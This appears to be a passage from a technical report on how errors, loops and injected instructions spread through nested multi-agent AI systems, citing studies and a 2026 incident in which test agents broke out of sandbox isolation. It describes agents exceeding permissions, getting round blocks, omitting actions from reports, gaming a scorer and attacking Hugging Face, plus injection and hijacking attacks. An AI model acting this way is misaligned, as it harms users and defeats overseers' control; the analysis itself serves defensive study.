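attempts. Each limit looks modest to the developer who sets it, but doubling all four raises the total to 57,600. Depth matters even more if subagents can start subagents of their own, as they can in Claude Code. If every agent starts three, five levels contain 363 subagents.

A run that is not under attack rarely comes close to the maximum, because most calls succeed at the first attempt and most subagents finish early. An attacker who can make a tool fail pushes the run towards the maximum. The software then makes all three attempts at each call, and the model may respond to the error with another call.

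A limit on an inner loop doesn't bound the total number of tool calls if the outer loop has no limit. Suppose an evaluator, a second model that judges a subagent's work, sends the work back until it is good enough. The limit of 15 tool calls ends each run of the subagent, but every rejection starts a new run that can make another 15 calls. IAL-Scan therefore doesn't count a limit on the inner agent as protection for the outer loop.

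### Overload that outlasts its cause

Distributed systems had this problem long before language models, and engineers call it retry amplification. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one request at the top can become 27 at the bottom. The service at the bottom is often failing because it is overloaded, and the retries add to its load.

Retries can also keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Suppose the shop's test runner can handle 100 jobs a minute and the agents send it 60. A brief fault creates a backlog, and jobs now take longer than the agents' timeout, so the agents resend each job, making up to three attempts in all. The test runner now receives up to 180 jobs a minute and spends its time on attempts the agents have already abandoned, so the backlog persists after the fault is over.

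If normal demand is $D$, capacity is $C$ and each job gets up to $r$ attempts, overload can sustain itself when

$$rD > C$$

In this example the danger begins at about 33 jobs a minute, a third of what the test runner can handle. Below that rate, the service recovers without help.

Each loop ends because every agent gives up after three attempts, but new jobs keep arriving, so a limit on each job doesn't limit the total load. Operators can end the failure by holding back new work until the backlog clears. Amazon's engineers did something similar during the October 2025 outage, when EC2's lease manager was falling behind on retries. Operators can also prevent the failure by limiting retries to a share of all traffic. If retries may add at most 10% to the first attempts, the test runner never receives more than 66 jobs a minute.

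Language agents may make outages sustained by retries harder to prevent. When the software gives up after, say, three attempts, the model reads the error and may try again with different arguments, or with a different tool that relies on the same service. A counter of identical requests won't count these as retries. An attacker might need only a short burst of traffic to start an outage that the victim's own agents then sustain.

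### Two agents that talked for nine days

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to create an endless loop. They gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks looking for weaknesses. The web version of the paper dates the study to 2–22 February 2026.

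The looping test followed a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their worried owner shut one of them down. It then emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more, so there had been no endless loop. The researchers decided to see whether they could produce a real one. In all four attempts, someone other than the owner gave the instructions over Discord:

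1. The researcher asked an agent named Ash to check for recently changed files until nothing changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that checking the file would change it. Ash handed the task to two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
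3. Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Along the way they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

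The nine-day exchange was a real loop, but it used fewer than five tokens a minute. By comparison, *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 179,000 tokens for an average customer-service task with no attack. The figure of 60,000 tokens for the exchange may be an undercount, because the software behind Ash and Flux adds their instruction files to every prompt and the count may exclude those files. If it includes them, the agents can't have exchanged many messages.

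Ash and Flux were following an instruction that had no end, from a person who had no authority over them. A limit on tool calls per turn wouldn't have stopped them, because each turn could be short while the loop ran between the two agents. An agent's own decision to stop isn't a reliable limit either. In another case in the study, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it couldn't block incoming messages and replied whenever someone new addressed it.

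Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources. That conclusion doesn't fit the file check, which ended after about three minutes. The background scripts are arguably a more serious finding than the long conversation, because they keep running without a model making further decisions.

Press accounts differ in accuracy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests* gives the nine days and the 60,000 tokens correctly. The blog Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that interactions between agents led to "vast over-consumption of computing resources" and denial-of-service attacks. The looping case doesn't support the claim about computing resources. In the case that the study labels denial of service, a researcher overloaded a mail server by sending about ten emails with large attachments.

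### Loops that an attacker starts

An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an agent repeat itself. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested this on 144 simulated tasks by adding an instruction to repeat the previous action many times. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude-2. The attack aimed to keep the agent busy until it reached its maximum number of rounds, so the run still ended, but with the task unfinished.

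Those tests put the instruction into the user's request, which an outsider usually can't alter. The attack succeeded much less often when it arrived through outside content. Against an email agent, it succeeded in 90% of cases through the user's request but in only 20% through an incoming email. Against an agent that analysed data files, the rate fell from 85% to zero. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

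*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for groups of agents. An agent that receives the message keeps repeating it and passes it to its neighbours, which do the same. In tests on groups of ten, 30% to 92% of the agents ended up stuck, depending on the model and the framework.

The CORBA study compared its attack with a simpler one adapted from *Breaking Agents*, which blocked 31% to 64% of the agents in groups of ten. The study reports that CORBA is the stronger attack, but that wasn't true of every model. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the simpler attack did slightly better in groups of ten, and in groups of five on the framework AutoGen it blocked 74% of the agents while CORBA blocked 22%. CORBA was stronger in every test where each agent could talk only to certain others, as in a chain or a ring. The study didn't measure how many tokens the stuck agents used.

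A language model monitoring the conversation stopped fewer than a quarter of the CORBA attacks. It had instructions to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, but a bare request to repeat a message contains neither violence nor pornography. Zhou and colleagues therefore show that a content filter is a poor defence against loops. They didn't test a limit on the number of messages, which would stop the repetition without judging the text.

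### One budget for the whole run

A shared budget prevents limits from multiplying. Every call at every level, including retries, counts against the same budget, and the software refuses further calls once it is used up. With a budget of 400 calls, the orchestrator and its subagents together stop at 400 instead of 3,600. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide such budgets by default, apply them along the entire feedback path, and warn developers about any cycle that no limit covers.

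With a single shared account, one hostile subagent can use up all 400 calls. The operator could instead divide them into eight shares of 50. A hostile subagent B could then waste only 50 calls, but an honest subagent A that needs 60 would fail even if the other shares were mostly unused.

Chen and colleagues combine an overall cap with a separate token budget for each subtask. Trusted software, which they call the host, works from a fixed list of subtasks that the agent can't extend. Each subtask receives its budget once, and neither a retry nor a new plan renews it. The host decides whether a subtask is complete by checking records, such as an order in the shop's database, and doesn't rely on the agent's report.

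The budget comes from earlier runs without attacks. The host takes a high estimate $\hat{Y}$ of what a subtask needs, or the most that its first call could cost, $q_1$, if that is larger, and adds 2%:

$$B = 1.02 \times \max(\hat{Y},\, q_1)$$

If the estimate is 40,000 tokens and the first call could cost 25,000, the subtask gets 40,800.

Every call passes through a gateway, which reserves enough tokens for the worst case before it sends the call. The worst case is the full prompt, the longest answer the model may give, and a small margin for error. Afterwards the gateway returns whatever the call didn't use. At any moment, the overall cap $H$ equals

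$$H = S + P + A$$

where $S$ is what the run has spent, $P$ is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress, and $A$ is everything still unspent. No call can cost more than its reservation, so spending can't exceed $H$. Reserving tokens in advance also prevents a check-to-use race in which two simultaneous calls each see 10,000 tokens left and both spend them.

The gateway also stops a subtask that makes no progress. The signs are identical calls, the same error repeated, or a series of steps that changes nothing in the records. A stopped subtask may continue using tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the cap and allows three attempts per run. The pool never refills, so an attacker can't get more tokens by causing more failures.

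Lack of progress is hard to detect outside such well-defined tasks. A check for identical messages might not have caught Ash and Flux, since their conversation developed into a project of its own. A check for changed records works only if someone has specified what should change. An agent waiting for a slow deployment also has a good reason to repeat the same call.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no token budgets. The table gives the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest strength of each attack.

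| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in success rate with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | none |
| Up to four additions of 128 KiB of text to the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| 512 KiB of text added to one tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

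The budgets reduced use by only 5% under the timeout errors, the attack most relevant to endless loops. That attack was mild. It stopped after four errors, which raised the comparison agent's use by 22%. Both agents also had the same limits on steps and running time. The cap would end a loop that would not stop by itself, but the experiment didn't include such a loop.

The large saving on oversized tool results may come simply from the gateway's limit on the size of each result, rather than its limit on total spending. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two limits separately. Their strongest attack multiplied the cost of a task by about five, but in another study they cite, the cost per query rose by a factor of up to 658. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about the most extreme cases.

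### Legitimate work that a limit cuts short

Any limit will also stop some legitimate runs that take a long time. Chen and colleagues allow 100 model calls per run, which is enough for most customer-service requests. A single turn of Codex may contain hundreds of tool calls, so the same limit would interrupt ordinary programming work.

Without an attack, the budgets did little visible harm. The overall success rate stayed at 76% with Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% with the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Success rates fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in three of the ten combinations of model and subject area. Each drop was one or two tasks, so chance could explain them.

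These tasks resembled the ones the host had used to calculate the budgets, so an unusually long task might fare worse. The calculation aims to cover about 95% of ordinary tasks but doesn't guarantee it, and the rest depend on the recovery pool. With these settings, it needs at least 19 sample tasks of each kind. One of the five subject areas had only three sample tasks, and the paper doesn't explain how that area's budget was set.

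It is also unclear how Chen and colleagues handled failed samples. As described, the method treats a failed sample task as needing an unlimited budget, and it can't set a budget if the agent fails more than about one sample in twenty. The agents failed 14% to 24% of the test tasks, so the researchers presumably repeated or selected their sample runs. If they kept only the successful runs, the budgets may be too tight for difficult tasks.

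The drawback of a hard limit is clearest in the attacked runs without a recovery pool. Averaged over all attack strengths, agents with budgets but no recovery completed 21% of tasks when the attacker added text to the history. The agent without budgets completed 57% at the highest strength of that attack. Under false timeout errors, the corresponding figures were 31% and 43%. An attacker who fails to run up the owner's bill can therefore still stop the work by exhausting the budget.

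The recovery pool raised average success rates to 58% for text added to the history, 64% for oversized tool results, and 55% for timeout errors. Recovery worked least well against timeout errors, where 59% of the subtasks that entered the pool were eventually completed, compared with 77% and 81% under the other two attacks.

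## How errors and injected instructions pass from loop to loop

A budget limits how many steps an attacker can cause, but a single step may be enough if hostile text reaches an agent with dangerous permissions. The agent that first reads the text often has few permissions. This offers little protection in nested loops, because the agent's report becomes an observation for a loop with more permissions.

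### The confused deputy

Suppose subagent A in the online shop may read bug reports and edit code, but can't change the live site.

1. A opens a bug report from an outsider, which falsely claims that payments will keep failing until somebody switches off the fraud check.
2. A repeats the claim in its report to the orchestrator, as part of what it found out about the bug.
3. The orchestrator reads this as the result of a task it assigned. Nothing in the report indicates that the claim came from a stranger.
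4. The orchestrator tells subagent B, which may change live settings, to switch off the fraud check, and B does so.

No agent exceeded its permissions, and the outsider had none. Security engineers call a program in the orchestrator's position a confused deputy. It has authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents pass on, such as the text of a web page, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent acts next. An attacker who inserts a false status report into the metadata can therefore change what the orchestrator takes the task to require, without persuading any agent to do something it recognises as harmful.

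In the shop, the text passed from a subagent up to its orchestrator. Text can also pass between agents of equal rank that read each other's messages. It can reach a later run when an agent saves it in a memory, a summary or a shared file that the later run reads.

### Hijacked control flow

Triedman and colleagues call their attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents act and in what order. They tested it on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page, and the page led the agents to a false error report. They counted the attack as successful if the system tried to run the attacker's program, which would have given the attacker control of the user's machine.

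| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for these results, but their figures for the individual models average about 49% to 77%. They seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages with those for another version of the attack.

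When a user directly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Three kinds of prompt injection from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking differs in kind from prompt injection, but this overstates the difference, because a false error report is also text in the data that an agent acts on. Their results do show that testing an agent alone with openly harmful requests does little to predict how its team of agents will behave.

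The logs show why cautious agents didn't prevent the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent wrote some with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. Even when a refusal reaches the orchestrator, the orchestrator may treat it as an ordinary failed step, which its job is to work around.

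The attack can work without an orchestrator. In the fixed-order version of AutoGen, no agent chooses who acts next, but each agent sees part of what the others have done, and the agent that runs code always gets a turn.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers added no defences, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products. The weakness may be harder to remove than the rates suggest. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work by members of the same group, in which reasoning about whether an action fitted the user's intent didn't prevent these attacks. This is plausible because a user who asks for a file wants the system to get past any error that blocks access to it.

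### Harm that begins with an ordinary error

False error reports succeed as attacks because agents have learned to work around real errors. Jha and colleagues studied how agents respond to real errors when nobody is attacking. They gave five agent systems simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a website, and simulated faults such as a missing page or a denied permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent took at least one action that the study classed as harmful or unsafe at medium or high severity. Agents searched unrelated parts of the computer, raised their own permissions, got around blocks and emailed strangers. Jha and colleagues call this an accidental meltdown. In 406 successful runs without a fault, they found only one behaviour of that severity.

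The 65% figure depends on the choice of faults and on a broad definition of harm. About four in ten runs involved missing web pages, and several agents had unrestricted access to their test machine. A language model did the grading. Human experts agreed with it on 96.5% of the behaviour labels they checked, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

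The most important finding for nested loops is that 41% of the medium- and high-severity actions that agents completed didn't appear in their final reports. An orchestrator relying on such a report would not know that its subagent had changed a permission or emailed someone. A report can also be wrong about the task itself. One agent asked for a data set but received the code of a web page. It treated the code as data, calculated statistics from it and reported a successful analysis. An outer loop would have received those meaningless figures as a finished result.

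While Jha and colleagues were preparing the study, one error passed through several loops outside their system. They had asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. The agent tried variations of the address, then found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One of the files was a well-known AI safety test that included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's account controls flagged and blocked the account and notified its billing contact, and the matter reached the university's administration and campus security. Their reactions are understandable if they saw only the bioweapon text and didn't know the agent had been looking for a different file.

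### Between peers

Agents of equal rank can't give each other orders, but they can pass on trust that nobody has properly checked. Shapira and colleagues describe two agents, Doug and Mira, that received an email from a researcher posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner on Discord, where an impostor would also have confirmed being the owner. They also took their agreement as confirmation, and one of them called it "good redundancy". If each check misses 10% of frauds, two independent checks together miss 1%, but two that rely on the same Discord account still miss 10%.

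In a later test, a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash, told it about an invented emergency and falsely accused a named person. Ash emailed a warning to its whole mailing list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented this. The recipients got the accusation from an agent they knew, so this was a lateral version of the confused deputy problem.

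Caution can spread the same way. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira had complied. When the two read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same pattern on both of them, and Mira agreed to refuse in future. In another test, an agent rejected every attempt to make it broadcast hostile instructions to other agents, including attempts that hid the instructions in encoded text and in an image. These are single cases, so they don't indicate how often peers mislead or protect each other. Mira's change of mind is reassuring only because Doug was right, since a hostile peer might have talked Mira out of a sensible precaution just as easily.

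### Through memory and shared files

Text in a memory file can take effect long after it is saved. A researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules. When someone reminded Ash of the day, it followed the rules, and on one holiday it sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. In effect, this was a check-to-use race whose gap never closed, because Ash accepted the document once and kept using it as it changed.

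Ash also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being told to, and explained what the document was for. Shapira and colleagues treat this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. But they don't report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis followed the rules, so the case shows only that harmful instructions reached other agents.

Memory can preserve an unsafe workaround even without an attacker. In one run by Jha and colleagues, Claude Code couldn't download a file and worked out that something was blocking its network access. It recorded this in the project's memory and stopped, but was restarted by a setting that makes the agent persist until it reaches its goal. It then got around the block, saved working instructions for doing so in the memory, and didn't mention that note in its final answer. A later agent on the same project would find the instructions among the project's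 ordinary notes.

Warnings may not last as long as errors and injected instructions. The agent Ash recognised an impostor in one Discord channel because the user's permanent ID didn't match the owner's. When the same person opened a private channel under the owner's name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, so it accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its memory files when asked.

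### When a message spreads

If every agent that accepts a hostile message also passes it on, the message may spread like an infection. Suppose a compromised agent contacts $c$ others per cycle, each accepts with probability $p$, and the text stays in the agent's context for $T$ cycles. On average, the agent then infects

$$R = c\,p\,T$$

others. With 3 contacts per cycle, a probability of 0.1 and 5 cycles, $R$ is 1.5. The message spreads, because each generation of infected agents is on average half as large again as the one before. If the operator clears each agent's context after 3 cycles, $R$ falls to 0.9 and the message dies out.

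Chance matters while few agents have the message. Even if each agent passes it to an average of 1.5 new agents, a message that starts with one agent dies out by itself in about 39% of cases. At an average of 0.9, the message always dies out, but it first reaches an average of ten agents, including the one it started with, which is more than many teams have.

The calculation assumes that every contact is with an agent that doesn't yet have the message, that each contact has the same independent chance of accepting it, that every infected agent behaves like the first one, and that clearing the context removes the text completely. In a fixed team, the first assumption soon fails. If an agent contacts the same three others in all five cycles, each accepts the message at some point with probability $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, and $R$ is 1.23. If one of the three is the agent that sent it the message, only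 two are left to infect, so $R$ is 0.82 and the message dies out.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread across a map of which agents contact which. An agent's chance of adopting an error rises with the number of neighbours that have adopted it. Above a threshold, the early growth depends on the map's spectral radius, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. The spectral radius is 9 for ten agents that all message each other, and 3 if nine of them can communicate only through the tenth. In a one-way chain it is 0, so errors don't multiply, though an error can still travel to the end. When the researchers planted a marked error in the first agent's instructions, it advanced through such chains step by step.

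$T$ is the term an operator can control most, but clearing the context doesn't clear a memory file or a shared document. Ash could consult the constitution whenever someone mentioned it, so $T$ had no limit. A summary that replaces a long conversation may also keep the hostile text.

The attacker's choice of wording influences $p$, the chance that one message persuades one agent. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari in which self-replicating prompts led teams running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. That figure is the success rate of a whole attack, so it doesn't measure $p$. CORBA's repeating message also spreads from neighbour to neighbour, but the share of agents it blocked doesn't measure $p$ either.

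### Whether a checking orchestrator helps

If subagents report only to an orchestrator, every message passes through one point where the orchestrator could check it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets out assumptions under which the value of such a check can be calculated. Suppose each of $n$ subagents makes an error with probability $p$, the orchestrator detects each error with probability $d$, and one undetected error spoils the result. The probability of failure is then

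$$1-\bigl(1-(1-d)\,p\bigr)^n$$

If eight subagents each err 5% of the time, the result is wrong in 34% of cases without a check, and in 8% when the orchestrator detects four out of five errors.

This assumes that errors are independent and the detection rate stays constant. An attacker can undermine both assumptions. If all eight subagents read the same hostile page, they may return the same false answer, and an orchestrator that looks for disagreement will find none. The attacker can also word the page so that the orchestrator is unlikely to flag the false answer.

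*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured errors without an attacker in 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture. The last column of the table shows each architecture's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Architecture | "Error amplification" | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1 |
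| Independent: results joined without comparison | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised: agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid: orchestrator and some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised: orchestrator checks results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The factors 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't count wrong answers, so the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is weaker evidence for a checking orchestrator than it looks. Kim and colleagues put the corresponding factor for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table give even smaller differences. The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as extra work, since independent agents don't communicate and took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

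*Biological Motifs* presents these factors alongside its own theorem, but the theorem is about a different quantity. Under the theorem, a team of $n$ agents can fail at most $n$ times as often as a single agent. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so the factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, which is more direct evidence. Under an orchestrator, agents left out previously established information in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8%–25.2%. Contradictions fell from a baseline of 12.3%–18.7% to 9.1%. Peer debate reduced both almost as much, so the benefit seems to come from checking rather than from the orchestrator. Neither arrangement raised the share of completed tasks by much. Every architecture had the same token budget, and coordination used part of it.

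The orchestrator can be the weakest point in a system under attack. In the hijacked systems that had one, it turned a false report into an order. One set of tests on Crew AI measured how often a hostile local file could make the agents steal the user's data, and the attack succeeded more often with a more capable orchestrator. It succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and in 23% or 42% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, depending on which model the subagents used. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a better orchestrator carries out multi-step attacks more reliably.

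An orchestrator can make hostile instructions spread less often but to more agents. Suppose one of eight subagents is hostile. If it can message the other seven directly and each accepts with probability 0.1, there is a 52% chance that at least one accepts, and the average number that accept is 0.7. Suppose instead that it can reach them only through an orchestrator that catches 80% of hostile reports, and that the others carry out whatever the orchestrator assigns. The chance of any spread drops to 20%, but when it happens, all seven follow the hostile instruction, so the average number doubles to 1.4. The attacker can also use every permission the orchestrator holds.

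## Connections between agents that were meant to be separate

An orchestrator can check only the messages that pass through it, but agents can also affect each other through paths that nobody planned. Hidden coupling occurs when control loops that the designer treats as independent affect one another or respond similarly to the same cause.

Suppose the online shop has two teams of agents working on unrelated jobs, and neither team knows the other exists. Both use the same test runner, so a burst of tests from one team delays the other's results. If the test runner keeps temporary files between jobs, agents in one team can read files left by the other. The test runner also scores both teams' work, so if one of its tests wrongly accepts code that charges customers twice, both teams may deliver such code. And if all the agents are copies of one model, an ambiguous line in the shop's documentation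 may mislead them all in the same way without any contact between them.

### Why a low failure rate can mislead

Suppose an operator tests agents one at a time and finds that an agent misbehaves on 1% of days. The operator then runs 100 of them. If they are independent, the probability that at least 50 misbehave on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=50}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{100-k}\approx 6\times 10^{-72}$$

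which is zero for any practical purpose.

Now suppose the agents share a cause of failure, such as a task that can't be done as instructed. It occurs on a fraction $c$ of days. On those days each agent misbehaves with probability $h$, and on all other days with probability $l$. With $c$ at 1%, $h$ at 60% and $l$ at 0.4%, the average rate for one agent is

$$c\,h+(1-c)\,l = 0.01\times 0.6+0.99\times 0.004\approx 0.01$$

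This is the same 1% as before, but the probability that at least 50 misbehave together is now about 0.98%, almost as high as the probability of the cause.

Testing single agents can't distinguish the two situations, because the rate is 1% in both. Testing a thousand agents on one day doesn't help much either, because the cause is absent on 99 days in 100. The operator would need 299 days of tests for a 95% chance of including a day when the cause is present. It is much quicker to guess the cause and create it on purpose, for example by giving every agent an impossible task.

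Contact between agents can have a similar effect. If one agent's misbehaviour makes others more likely to misbehave, and the spread is above the threshold discussed earlier, a single failure may cause many more.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents came to work together. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August.

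The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and intended them to have no contact. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could install software from one shared package service, and they could see text that other agents left there.

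The common cause was a set of tasks that probably had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given task from this group as one outside it.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

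A newcomer soon became the board's orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. The founding agent had the same task but a much smaller budget, and passed the newcomer its notes. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

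The agents spread a false belief along with their work. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some had read the paper and others had heard about the scorer on the board, so an agent that looked for a second opinion would have found many others who agreed, but only because they relied on the same paper.

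The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from the company's servers, and another reproduced and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, counting only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started.

All of these agents had already used an unauthorised channel, so they might have been more willing than most agents to break other rules. The timing is better evidence of coupling, because what they could read on the board had changed in a few hours, while their character can't have changed that quickly. Some also took the others' behaviour as a reason to join. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

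A low average can also hide a cluster. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (the exact number isn't public), the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. If agents had joined independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 on the board would have taken part, but at least 480 did.

### Copies that respond alike

Agents sometimes did the same thing without having been in touch. In this round of tests, some agents had started a message board by a different method about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board because the list of messages had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one for the same reason. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent came up with the idea independently. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second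 mailbox.

This is to be expected when copies of a model meet the same obstacle. It may also explain why agents immediately understood messages so terse that the investigators could hardly follow them.

Copies can also all fail to report a problem, even when there are many of them. The investigators searched the transcripts of all 1,200 agents and found none that alerted a person to what the others were doing. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, there would have been about 12 reports. Between three and six agents considered it, but some of these wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

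Agents also occasionally restrained one another through the board. One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

### The agents' motives

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

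| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons, so the two accounts are compatible. In an analysis that assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and 30% wanted solutions or records. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

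The lower half of the table is more informative about coupling. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so obedience to the self-appointed orchestrator doesn't explain the attack. Most agents seem to have joined for their own reasons, which were the same because they had the same kind of task, the same false belief about the scorer and the same news from the board.

But some agents acted against their own interest, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get results that would help the others. The volunteers were usually agents with little budget left, and other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. A designer can't assume that agents will stay apart just because they are scored separately.

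### What the investigators could not establish

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators didn't notice them lying but say they can't rule it out. These problems make judgements about motive and about how well the agents cooperated less reliable than the quoted messages and large counts, which are fairly safe.

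The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. Their records covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so nobody can say how the attack would have continued.

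OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it could remove confidential details from the text. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The only source on that is OpenAI's own review, which found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model.

### How far the case carries over

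This happened in one developer's test environment, under conditions that favoured it. The tasks required break-ins, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and many agents had budgets that let them run for days. The case shows that agents in separate sandboxes can organise themselves on a large scale, but not how often this happens in ordinary products.

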